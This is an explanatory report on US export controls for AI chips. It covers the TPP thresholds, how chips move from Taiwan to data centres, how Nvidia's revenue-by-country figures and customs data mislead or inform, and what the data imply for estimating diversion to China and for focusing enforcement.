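# Where AI chips are sold and where export-control enforcement should focus

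## How are AI chips controlled, and how do they reach a buyer?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models in data centres. That work is mostly multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an AI chip does many of these calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, including the H100, released in 2022, and the newer Blackwell family. Google and Amazon design their own. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. Nvidia's chips made up more than 66% of the computing capacity in use. The H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, and the largest AI projects need tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.

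The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of the restrictions, introduced them in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule that took effect in stages over two weeks. BIS argued that China was putting vast resources into modernising its armed forces, in part through "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of turning commercial technology to military use. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explained the link to AI in more detail. Advanced chips train AI models, and BIS expected such models to help with weapons design, military planning and logistics, and surveillance.

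Washington is divided over whether the controls serve that purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes one camp that wants China to keep depending on American chips and another that thinks sales fill gaps China cannot yet fill itself. Policy has shifted along with this debate. BIS tightened the rules in 2023 and again in early 2025, then in August 2025 approved sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for that market.

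### What the law covers

BIS writes the export regulations, decides on licence applications and investigates breaches. It also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign firms and people who can receive controlled goods only under licence. Its officials may carry out end-use checks abroad, within the limits of the host country's laws, before BIS grants a licence or after the goods arrive. These checks are meant to confirm that an item is where the exporter said it would be and that the stated user has it.

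The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines three terms used throughout this subject. An *export* is a shipment out of the United States. A *reexport* is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within a single foreign country, so a chip can stay in the same building and still need a new licence. Stopovers do not change a shipment's legal destination, so a chip sent from California to China through Kuala Lumpur counts as an export to China, and Malaysia is only a transit country.

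US export controls apply to the item rather than the seller, so they continue to apply after a sale. Goods of American origin remain subject to the regulations "wherever located". Most AI chips, however, are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. To control these, BIS relies on the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made chip if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it was made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product. The version of the rule for advanced chips applies to shipments to any country. A crate of H100s flown from Taipei to Singapore is therefore a reexport under US law, even though it never passes through US customs.

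Whether a chip under export-control jurisdiction needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going and who is buying it.

BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Group D:1 holds countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can belong to several groups. The 2022 rule covered only China and Macau. In 2023, BIS extended the licence requirement to all three groups, except countries also listed in A:5 or A:6, its groups of favoured partners. It did so in response to reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres outside China. Under the 2023 terms, applications for D:5 countries and Macau faced a presumption of denial, and applications for the other countries a presumption of approval. BIS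 has since changed the country list, most recently in November 2026, when it added five countries that belong to none of the three groups.

A company whose head office or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau needs a licence even when the chips are going to its branch in, say, Japan. This requirement dates from November 2023, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates it. It applies only when the seller has "knowledge" of who the goods are for, which limits the seller's liability for what its customers do later.

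### How the rules measure a chip

The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP. The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

and adds up the result over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The factor of 2 is there because chipmakers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually just the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication.

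Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the fastest version of the H100. That figure assumes "sparse" data, where half the entries are zeros that the chip can skip. The rule counts only dense data, which halves the rate to 1,979 trillion. Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, so the TPP is the same. The rule includes bit length so that a designer cannot change the score much by quoting the speed at a different precision.

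The 2023 threshold for the strictest category was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. A second test covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance per square millimetre of silicon is high enough. Without it, a buyer could assemble the same computing power from more, smaller chips.

TPP describes a single chip for legal purposes, while researchers compare whole fleets in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset of estimated shipments, divides each chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. For Google's TPUv7, that rate is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

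Both measures count only arithmetic. A chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange results with other chips, and either can slow it down. The October 2022 rule included a test of the speed of a chip's links to other chips, so Nvidia brought out the H800 for China, with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second and essentially the same arithmetic power for AI work. In 2023 BIS dropped the link test, and the H800 fell under the controls. Nvidia then brought out the H20 for China, which has far less arithmetic power but fast, plentiful memory, making it well suited to *inference*, the running of models after training. Counting only arithmetic gives the H20 a low score. It also gives the H200 the same score as the H100, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80.

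The gap is growing as AI companies use more of their capacity for inference. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6-fold. A sales or smuggling figure in H100-equivalents is best read as an amount of arithmetic, since how useful the chips are depends on which chips they were.

### From a factory in Taiwan to a data centre

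Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, and ship it to TSMC, which joins the memory and the processor in one package.

The packaged chip then goes into a server. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron build most AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware. A standard server holds eight chips, with recent models costing around $50,000 per chip, and Nvidia's larger systems put 72 in one rack. Some servers are assembled in Mexico, which shipped more than $60.4 billion worth to American AI data centres in the first half of 2026, largely from plants that work for Taiwanese manufacturers, according to Mexico News Daily's *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*.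 A chip may enter Mexico from Taiwan and leave in a server bound for Texas, so counting Taiwan's shipments to Mexico as Mexican purchases would misidentify the buyer's country.

Nvidia often sells its chips to a company other than the one that will use them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites a 2023 estimate that servers packaged by Nvidia brought in about 20% of its data-centre revenue. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold the rest. Google's chips have a shorter commercial path because Google buys them from Broadcom, which handles the orders to TSMC, and then installs most of them in its own data centres.

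In a hypothetical but ordinary order, an American server maker buys chips from Nvidia and asks Nvidia to bill its Singapore office. A contractor in Taiwan builds the servers. A distributor in Singapore takes delivery and sells them to an Australian cloud company, which installs them in Malaysia and rents them to a firm in India.

| Step | Country on the invoice | Countries on the customs form | Where the chip is afterwards |
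|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes the chip for Nvidia | United States | None: no border crossed | Taiwan |
| Nvidia sells it to the server maker | Singapore | None: delivered within Taiwan | Taiwan |
| The server maker sells the server to the distributor | Singapore | Taiwan to Singapore | Singapore |
| The distributor sells it to the cloud company | Australia | Singapore to Malaysia | Malaysia |
| The cloud company rents it out | India | None: nothing moves | Malaysia |

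Suppose someone reports that the chip was "sold to Singapore". That is true if the source is Nvidia's accounts sorted by *billing location*, the country where Nvidia sends its invoice, even though the chip was in Taiwan at the time. Accounts sorted by *customer headquarters* would put the same sale under the United States, where the server maker is based. Taiwan's customs records correctly show a server going to Singapore, but it stayed there only while the distributor held it. If the server maker had shipped it directly from Taiwan to Malaysia and the distributor had handled only the paperwork, Singapore's customs would have no record of it. All these records are accurate, and they can omit the country where the chip ended up without anyone making a mistake or committing a crime. A large Singapore figure in a chipmaker's accounts is therefore weak evidence of smuggling through Singapore.

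The paper trail is also thinnest for shipments that start outside the United States, which the US government might most want to track. Since the 2023 rule, American exporters have had to print the control classification of AI chips on the commercial invoice, so that later holders know what they have. American export filings cover goods that leave the United States. No shipment in the example does, so BIS would have to learn of each movement from a licence application, a company's records or a foreign customs service. Licence applications have become a fuller source since 19 November 2026, when Singapore and Malaysia joined the list of destinations that need one, with an exception for many buyers based in the United States, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

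### Resale, diversion and remote access

Most of the steps in that order are resales, which are lawful as long as the rules allow, or BIS has licensed, each new holder, place and use. Resale is the ordinary business of server makers and distributors. Even a second-hand sale between two Malaysian companies can be lawful, although US law may count it as an in-country transfer.

*Diversion* means moving a controlled chip to a country, user or use that the rules forbid. Smuggling is diversion across a border, such as the distributor in Singapore sending the servers on to Shenzhen without a licence. Diversion can also happen within a country, for example if the Australian company secretly handed over its Malaysian machines to the local branch of a Chinese firm. Customs officers would have no chance to stop that handover because it would not cross a border. Smuggled chips usually change hands again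 once they are in China. Epoch AI calls this second, illicit market "resale" and estimates its size separately from that of smuggling.

*Remote access* lets a customer use chips without moving them. A Chinese company could rent the Malaysian servers over a network and train a model on them from Beijing without owning or importing any chips. The customs records would be in order, and an inspector would find every server in its rack. Whether the rental is lawful depends on what the chip supplier knows and how much computing power the customer gets. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips bound for a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H100s.

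## What do chipmakers' accounts show about where sales go?

Companies listed on American exchanges must report how much of their revenue comes from abroad and name any foreign country that accounts for a material share. American accounting standards let a chipmaker assign a sale to the country on the invoice, the country of delivery or the country of the buyer's head office, provided it discloses which. Any of these methods gives investors some idea of how exposed a company is to one market's politics or economy, which is mostly what they want to know. But the same figures can badly mislead export-control officials, who want to know where the hardware is.

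Nvidia reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters. *Segment Information*, a note to its annual report, divides revenue of $215.9 billion this way for fiscal 2026, which ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the three months to 26 July 2026, does the same for a further $96.2 billion.

| Customer headquarters | Fiscal 2026, $bn | Share | Quarter to 26 July 2026, $bn | Share |
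|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 149.6 | 69% | 60.1 | 62% |
| Taiwan | 42.3 | 20% | 27.0 | 28% |
| China, including Hong Kong | 19.7 | 9% | 7.9 | 8% |
| Other | 4.3 | 2% | 1.3 | 1% |
| Total | 215.9 | 100% | 96.2 | 100% |

These figures cover everything Nvidia sells. Its Data Center business brought in $193.7 billion in fiscal 2026, or 90% of total revenue. Of that, $31.4 billion came from networking equipment and the rest from computing products, the category that includes AI chips. Data-centre computing products made up 75% of Nvidia's total revenue. Gaming brought in $16.0 billion, and the rest came from products for workstations, cars and other uses. Nvidia reports revenue by product and by country separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $19.7 billion from Chinese customers was for AI chips.

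The table lists headquarters for *direct* customers, the companies that pay Nvidia, which include distributors and server makers. The "Other" row, which includes Europe, Japan, South Korea, India, the Gulf states and all of South-East Asia, accounts for only 2% of revenue. But data centres in those places can also buy Nvidia chips inside servers from Dell, Supermicro or a Taiwanese manufacturer, and Nvidia then counts the sale as American or Taiwanese. The row also includes Singapore and Malaysia, which BIS added to its licensing list in November 2026. Customers based in those two countries therefore cannot have bought more than $4.3 billion of goods directly from Nvidia in fiscal 2026, but that figure excludes anything they bought from other companies.

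Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 Data Center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers based in the United States and Europe. Its total revenue from Taiwanese customers was $42.3 billion, so this portion was at most about $32 billion. The estimate reflects where end customers are based, which may not be where the chips are installed. If an American cloud company has a Taiwanese firm build servers for a data centre in Malaysia, the chips go to Malaysia, but Nvidia counts the sale as Taiwanese in its revenue table and as American in its estimate.

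Nvidia's sales are also concentrated among a few firms. One direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue in fiscal 2026, or about $47.5 billion, and another for 14%. Nvidia does not name either. The larger one must be American, because Nvidia earned less from all its Taiwanese customers combined than from this one customer.

The split between countries can change sharply from one quarter to the next. American customers' share of sales fell from 78% in the previous quarter to 62% in the July quarter, while Taiwanese customers' share rose from 15% to 28%. The previous quarter's figures come from subtracting the July quarter from the half-year totals in the same report. One possible reason for the shift is a change in who placed the orders. If an American cloud company stops buying chips itself and has its Taiwanese server maker buy them, billions of dollars in sales move from the American row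 to the Taiwanese row, though the chips may go to the same buildings as before.

Nvidia had published no newer table by 6 December 2026. It announced revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, including $107.6 billion from Data Center, but on 4 December it notified the Securities and Exchange Commission that the full report would be late. According to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026), Nvidia told investors to stop relying on its earlier assessments of its financial controls and on the related opinion from its auditor, PwC. An independent board review is examining undisclosed ties involving senior executives. A material weakness in those controls means there is a reasonable possibility that a significant error could get past the company's checks. Investors now have less assurance that the revenue figures above are right,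 although the weakness does not show that they are wrong.

### Sales to Chinese companies and sales to China

The China row is the one most likely to interest an export-control official, but it does not measure sales into China. Nvidia discusses those sales, which are small, elsewhere in its accounts. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, in the fiscal 2026 annual report, puts revenue from the H20 licences that the US government granted in August 2025 at about $60 million. In February 2026 the government also licensed small amounts of the more powerful H200 for named Chinese customers. Nvidia had sold none by the time of that report. By August 2026 it had shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed, because the Chinese government restricted the purchases. These shipments came to less than 1% of Data Center revenue in the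 July quarter, or less than $890 million.

Customers headquartered in China paid Nvidia $7.9 billion in one quarter, yet Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China in its forecast for the next.

Gaming and workstation products explain part of the difference, but hardly all of it. Even with H200 shipments at their upper limit, about $7.0 billion of the $7.9 billion remains. Nvidia's worldwide sales outside its Data Center business were $7.2 billion in the July quarter, so Chinese companies would have had to buy 97% of all its gaming, workstation and automotive products to account for that remainder. Some of the $7.9 billion was therefore almost certainly for other data-centre products, either networking equipment or chips for use outside China.

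The buyer may also be a manufacturer filling someone else's order. Lenovo, a computer maker incorporated in Hong Kong, sells servers around the world. A sale to such a company could add to Nvidia's China row even if the server ends up in Germany. Nvidia does not name the customers in that row, so Lenovo is only a hypothetical example.

Some of these purchases may need a licence under the rule for companies with Chinese headquarters, but the accounts do not separate controlled products from uncontrolled ones, or licensed sales from those that needed no licence. BIS could separate them by comparing Nvidia's invoices with its own licence files. The $7.9 billion figure is a good reason to make that comparison, though it is not evidence that anyone broke the rules.

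### One year's sales under two definitions

Until late 2025 Nvidia reported its revenue by customers' billing location. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026 it switched to the location of customers' headquarters, which it said gives a better picture of the geography of its revenue (Nvidia, *Form 10-Q* for the three months to 26 October 2025). It also recalculated earlier years, so the same sales can be compared under both definitions. In the table for fiscal 2025 below, the first column comes from Nvidia's original annual report and the second from the recalculation.

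| Fiscal 2025 revenue, $bn | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | No separate row |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

Singapore no longer has its own row, and any customers based there are counted under "Other". Singapore and "Other" together came to $31.6 billion under the old method, but only $4.4 billion under the new one. Of the $27.2 billion that moved, 60% went to the United States, 29% to China and 11% to Taiwan. Much of what looked like Asian demand came from American companies that had their invoices addressed to Asia.

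China's gain of $7.9 billion means that Chinese companies must have had at least that much of their purchases invoiced outside China. The true figure could be higher, because some foreign companies may have had goods invoiced inside China, and those sales would offset part of the gain. The gain was $2.0 billion a year earlier, so it roughly quadrupled while Nvidia's revenue slightly more than doubled.

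A Chinese company may have many lawful reasons to receive an invoice abroad, so the $7.9 billion is not an estimate of smuggling. The company may run a games business in Singapore, build servers for foreign buyers, or buy networking equipment for an overseas office. If the goods were controlled chips, it may have held a licence. The invoice also gives no delivery address, so some of the goods could have gone to China lawfully, as the H20 could throughout fiscal 2025.

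The smuggling reading is also doubtful because these sales are to customers that Nvidia itself classes as Chinese. A front company for a Chinese buyer would try to pass as Singaporean or Malaysian, and if it succeeded, Nvidia would count its purchases in the "Other" row. If it bought from an American server maker, the purchases would be in the American row. Diversion through front companies would therefore tend to make the China figure too low. The gap is more useful for finding openly Chinese companies that buy through foreign offices, the group that the headquarters rule covers.

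The choice of definition also changes how concentrated Nvidia's sales appear to be. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each *s* is one country's share of revenue. If every sale went to one country, the index would be 1. If sales were spread equally over ten countries, it would be 0.1. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones. For fiscal 2025 the two tables give:

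By billing location: 0.469² + 0.181² + 0.158² + 0.131² + 0.060² ≈ 0.30

By customer headquarters: 0.594² + 0.181² + 0.192² + 0.033² ≈ 0.42

Both sums treat "Other" as a single country, which adds less than 0.004 to either result. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized countries that would produce the same concentration. For the same sales, that number is 3.3 by billing location and 2.4 by headquarters. The index by headquarters then rose to 0.53 in fiscal 2026. It fell from 0.64 to 0.48 between the April and July quarters of 2026.

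Neither figure helps much in deciding whether enforcement should focus on a few countries, because most of the index comes from the United States and the controls concern chips in other countries. Singapore is the largest foreign market by billing location, with 34% of foreign revenue, but it has at most 8% by headquarters. An agency that posted its inspectors abroad in proportion to Nvidia's sales would send a third of them to Singapore under the old definition and very few under the new one.

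### What Singapore's figures measure

Singapore's 18% share of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue drew attention in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong AI model and American politicians asked whether it had obtained chips through Singapore. The share seemed far too large for a city-state of about six million people.

Nvidia explained in its annual report for that year that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and that it almost always ships the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its total revenue, or under $2.6 billion. Tan See Leng, a Singaporean trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, which would be under $1.3 billion based on fiscal 2025 revenue. The two figures are compatible, since both are upper limits and they may cover different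 periods.

Using Nvidia's higher limit, at least $21.1 billion of the $23.7 billion that it billed to Singapore must have been for goods delivered elsewhere. When Nvidia began counting revenue by customers' headquarters, most of what it had listed under Singapore and "Other" was attributed to American companies. This suggests that many of the buyers billed in Singapore were American, like the server maker in the earlier example that had its invoice sent there.

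Nvidia's shipping figure is also limited because it covers only Nvidia's own deliveries. If Nvidia delivers chips to a factory in Taiwan and the factory's customer later sends the finished servers to Singapore, the chips reach Singapore but aren't counted in Nvidia's 2%. Customs records can include that second shipment because they cover goods that cross borders, whoever sold them.

Nvidia's subsidiary in Singapore booked about $104 billion of revenue in 2025, more than four times what Nvidia billed to customers there in fiscal 2025. The subsidiary's revenue reflects how Nvidia organises its business and doesn't measure how many chips entered Singapore, because a multinational can route sales through a subsidiary in one country to buyers in many others. If the Singapore subsidiary sells chips to a Taiwanese manufacturer that receives both the goods and the invoice in Taiwan, the subsidiary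 records the revenue, but the billing location, the customer's headquarters and the delivery address are all in Taiwan. A subsidiary's revenue can also include sales to other parts of the same group, which Nvidia leaves out of its consolidated accounts.

So Singapore handles a lot of the paperwork for chip sales, but Nvidia itself ships few chips there. Singapore's 18% share therefore doesn't show that chips are being smuggled through it on a large scale. This doesn't rule out wrongdoing by distributors there, since a company in Singapore can arrange an unlawful shipment between two other countries without handling the goods. Its invoices and bank records may be the best evidence of what happened.

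### How other companies divide their sales

Nvidia's competitors and customers use different methods, so their figures can't be combined to describe the whole market. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival in AI chips, sorted sales by billing location in its 2024 annual report. Its figures for China and Singapore are therefore comparable with those Nvidia reported under its old method, but much less comparable with Nvidia's current figures.

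Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, reports sales by world region, based mainly on the delivery location the customer specifies. It does this because ownership of most of its products passes to the buyer in Penang, Malaysia, and counting sales there would make Malaysia look like one of the largest chip markets in the world. Delivery locations can also mislead, because a chip's first delivery is often to a factory. Broadcom cautions that the end customers for products it ships to China are frequently in other countries.

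Server makers are a step closer to the data centre. Supermicro assigns sales to the country or region it ships to, so its method is the most useful of these for tracing hardware. But it mainly publishes broad totals, such as those for Asia and Europe, so readers cannot tell a delivery to Japan, a close US ally, from one to Malaysia, where BIS now requires a licence for many buyers. Dell reports only one figure for the United States and one for all foreign countries combined, and its revenue also includes office computers and storage equipment.

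Adding the companies' revenues together would count many chips twice. Suppose Nvidia sells a chip to Supermicro in California, which puts it in a server and ships it to Malaysia. Nvidia records American revenue, and Supermicro later records Asian revenue for the same chip, at a higher price because the server is included. Comparing the companies' percentages is also unreliable, because they assign sales to countries differently. A 20% share for China would be based on where AMD sends its invoices, where Broadcom delivers its products and where Nvidia's customers have their head offices.

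### What a regulator would need

An official looking for diverted chips needs to know each chip's model and serial number, the address where it is installed, who owns it, which company ultimately controls the owner, and who is using the chip if the owner rents it out. Chipmakers' accounts contain none of this. They report quarterly sales in dollars, with controlled and uncontrolled products in the same total, and don't show what happens to chips after the company sells them.

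Chipmakers' accounts are also too coarse to reveal even a large diversion. At about $50,000 per chip, the cost in a recent standard server, 10,000 diverted chips would be worth $500 million. Diverting them would be a serious breach of the controls, but their value would equal only 0.2% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026. Ordinary swings between quarters are far larger. For example, Nvidia's revenue from Taiwanese customers rose by about $15 billion, 30 times the value of those chips, between the April and July quarters of 2026.

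Company files already contain some of what the accounts leave out. Nvidia must have information about its customers' customers, because it estimated the American and European share of its Taiwanese sales. It also runs its own checks on buyers. The H200 licences go further by requiring each chip to pass an inspection in the United States before export to China. BIS can ask companies for their sales and delivery records, which would show far more than the published totals. But these records become less complete with each resale. If a distributor sells a server and the buyer resells it, Nvidia may have no record of where its chips are.

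## What do customs records show about where chips end up?

Customs records can show where a chip goes after its maker's accounts stop tracking it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* presents AI Chip Imports, a database that uses these records to estimate which countries the world's AI chips have gone to. It came out on 27 October 2026 and was updated on 12 November. The main finding is that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

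That leaves about 18% for the rest of the world, including Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan, Japan, India, the Gulf states and Europe. The headline figures do not break this share down further. Most of the argument about where to focus enforcement concerns this 18%, because chips installed in the United States need no export licence and chips in China are already beyond the reach of enforcement. Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The total at the end of 2025 was therefore about 20 million, and 18% of that is about 3.6 million.

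The American share seems to be rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news site's article on the launch (何, 2026), reported that the United States took 78% of new computing power in the first half of 2026 and that China had about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Epoch AI's own summary gives neither figure. The article matches that summary on the 72% and the 10%, but it wrongly describes Epoch AI as part of the University of Washington, so its other two figures deserve more caution.

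If the 78% is right, the American share before 2026 must have been well under 72%. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At a steady pace the cumulative total grows at the same rate, so six months earlier it was 1/√2.5, or 63%, of its present size. The first half of 2026 supplied the other 37%. Assuming that the 72% covers the period up to mid-2026, the earlier American share *s* has to satisfy

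0.63 × s + 0.37 × 0.78 = 0.72

which gives about 68%. The share of all other countries combined, including China, would then have fallen from 32% to 22%.

The stock of chips outside the United States was still growing fast. On the same assumptions, 29% of all the computing power ever sent there arrived in those six months. Export-control agencies have had a growing number of machines to track abroad, even as the American lead widened.

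### Chip counts and computing power

China can have 18% of the chips and 10% of the computing power if its chips are weaker than average. The two figures together imply that the average chip in China has about half the arithmetic power of the average chip elsewhere:

(10 ÷ 18) / (90 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.51

何 attributes the difference to China's reliance on less powerful models and to the export rules. Not all the models Nvidia made for China contributed to the gap. The A800 and H800, which Epoch AI puts at about 20% of the relevant Nvidia sales until late 2023, kept nearly all their arithmetic power. The H20, at about 13% of sales from February 2024 to April 2025, was far weaker. It performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second against the H100's 1,979 trillion, so almost seven H20s make one H100-equivalent.

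Counting chips is more useful for inspecting a data centre, while measuring computing power is more useful for judging how large a model China could train.

New models also change the ratio of computing power to chip count from one quarter to the next. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents. Claims about diversion have the same problem, since 10,000 smuggled chips could amount to about 1,500 H100-equivalents if they were H20s, or about 23,000 if they were Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell model.

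### From customs forms to national shares

The database combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. It takes advantage of the fact that, as 何 explains, companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Most chips therefore first cross a border when they leave Taiwan. The main exceptions are chips that stay there and chips that Chinese firms make in China.

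Working out each country's share from Taiwan's exports is harder, because customs forms have no separate category for AI chips. Customs services use the Harmonized System, an international list that gives each type of goods a six-digit code, to which countries can add their own digits. A bare processor comes under 8542.31. A board that carries several processors may come under 8473.30, the code for computer parts. A complete server may come under 8471.50, for processing units, or 8471.80, for other computer units. The same H100 can therefore change code twice between the packaging plant and the data centre, and an analyst who follows only one code will lose track of it.

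The codes are also very broad. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data platform OEC, uses 8542.31 as a stand-in for AI chips and 8471.80 for servers. World imports in 2023 came to $304 billion under the first and $35 billion under the second. The $304 billion is about five times Nvidia's revenue in its nearest financial year, so most of it must have been for other processors, such as those in phones, cars and household appliances. Hong Kong was the largest importer under the chip code, and the United States took only 4.9%. That share understates America's purchases of AI chips, because factories in Asia import most bare processors, while American data centres tend to import finished servers, which have a different code.

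BACI, a widely used international trade database, has no country row for Taiwan and places Taiwan's exports under "Other Asia, nes" (not elsewhere specified). World Trade Atlas (2026), a website that draws on BACI, found that this category led the world's exports of integrated circuits in 2024 with 23.9%, ahead of China with 17.6% and South Korea with 17.2%. China led exports of data-processing machines with 40.5%. These product categories include all kinds of chips, computers and parts. Taiwan's own customs data are better for following AI chips out of Taiwan because they list the destination.

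One way to tell an AI server from an ordinary one is by price, since customs forms give a shipment's value and usually its quantity or weight. At about $50,000 per chip, an eight-chip server is worth some $400,000, while an ordinary office server might cost $10,000. Suppose the machines on one route are all of these two types and have an average value of $205,000. Then half of them are AI servers, which account for 98% of the total value. Real shipments are harder to classify because they also include 72-chip racks, half-built servers and expensive machines with no AI chips. Price is also a poor guide to which chip model is inside, so an analyst converting dollars into H100-equivalents has to assume a mix of models for each country and quarter. Any error in that mix leads to an error in the estimate.

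Then there are reexports. What a country keeps is roughly

imports + domestic production − exports

If exports weren't subtracted, Mexico would look like a leading AI power because of its server factories. But subtracting them makes the result very sensitive to gaps in the export records. If a trading hub imports 100 servers, sends on 90 and keeps 10, but its customs service misses 5 of the 90, the hub will appear to have kept 15, which is 50% more than it did. The same error would hardly matter for a country that keeps nearly everything it imports.

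In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst who subtracted Malaysia's export figure would count $3.2 billion of servers as still in Malaysia, even though Chinese customs recorded them as arriving in China. Using the Chinese figure would count them in China, but only because Chinese customs happened to record them.

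Chips that China makes for its own use don't cross a border, so they have to be counted from production estimates. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the most important maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. If Huawei made twice that amount, the extra would still be less than 4% of Nvidia's output. An error that large would matter for studies of China's self-sufficiency, but it would barely change the American share.

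### How far off could the shares be?

The summary gives no error range for the 72% or the 10%, but a related estimate gives some idea of the uncertainty. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Google's own chips at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That estimate covers one company, which keeps most of the chips in its own data centres, so estimates for a country that imports through several middlemen are unlikely to be more precise.

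Smuggling could introduce a larger error. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That is 1.5% to 8% of the world total of 20 million, with a median of about 3%. If the import database missed all of these chips, China's share would be about 13% at the median and 18% at the top of the range, and the combined share of countries other than the United States and China would drop to 15% or 10%, respectively. The real error is probably smaller, because Chinese customs recorded some suspicious servers on arrival.

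These limitations don't change the finding that the United States is far ahead, but they make the smaller shares much less certain. One percentage point of the world total is about 200,000 H100-equivalents. An error of that size would barely affect the US share, but it would change a 2% share to 1% or 3%. Focusing enforcement on Malaysia, Thailand or the United Arab Emirates because it appeared to have slightly more chips than the other two would mean relying on the weakest part of the data.

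An import record also doesn't show what happened after arrival. Servers may sit in a warehouse for months because a data centre has no power connection yet. A cumulative count includes chips that have since broken down or been retired.

### Checks from other sources

Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) published two sets of charts in February 2026, one on large AI computing clusters and one on world imports of AI-related goods since January 2022. The cluster charts use Epoch AI's data, so their agreement with the import database would not be independent confirmation. The import series is more independent, but AI-related goods are a wider category than AI chips, and a world total cannot confirm any country's share. The Fed staff and Epoch AI agree that the data are weakest for China. The Fed treats its Chinese cluster figures as a lower bound, because they include only verified systems and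 China publishes little, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned expansion to 2030. Epoch AI's ownership figures for China are also likely to be low, because they leave out smuggled chips.

Counting the machines themselves is a better test of the 72% figure. In an earlier dataset of GPU clusters, Epoch AI found that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025 and China had 15%. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells. This method doesn't rely on customs codes, and its estimate of the American share is within a few points of the import database's. However, the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Large, well-publicised American sites may be easier to find than a few racks in a rented hall in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, which might explain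 why countries other than the United States and China account for only about 10% of the cluster data but 18% of the import data.

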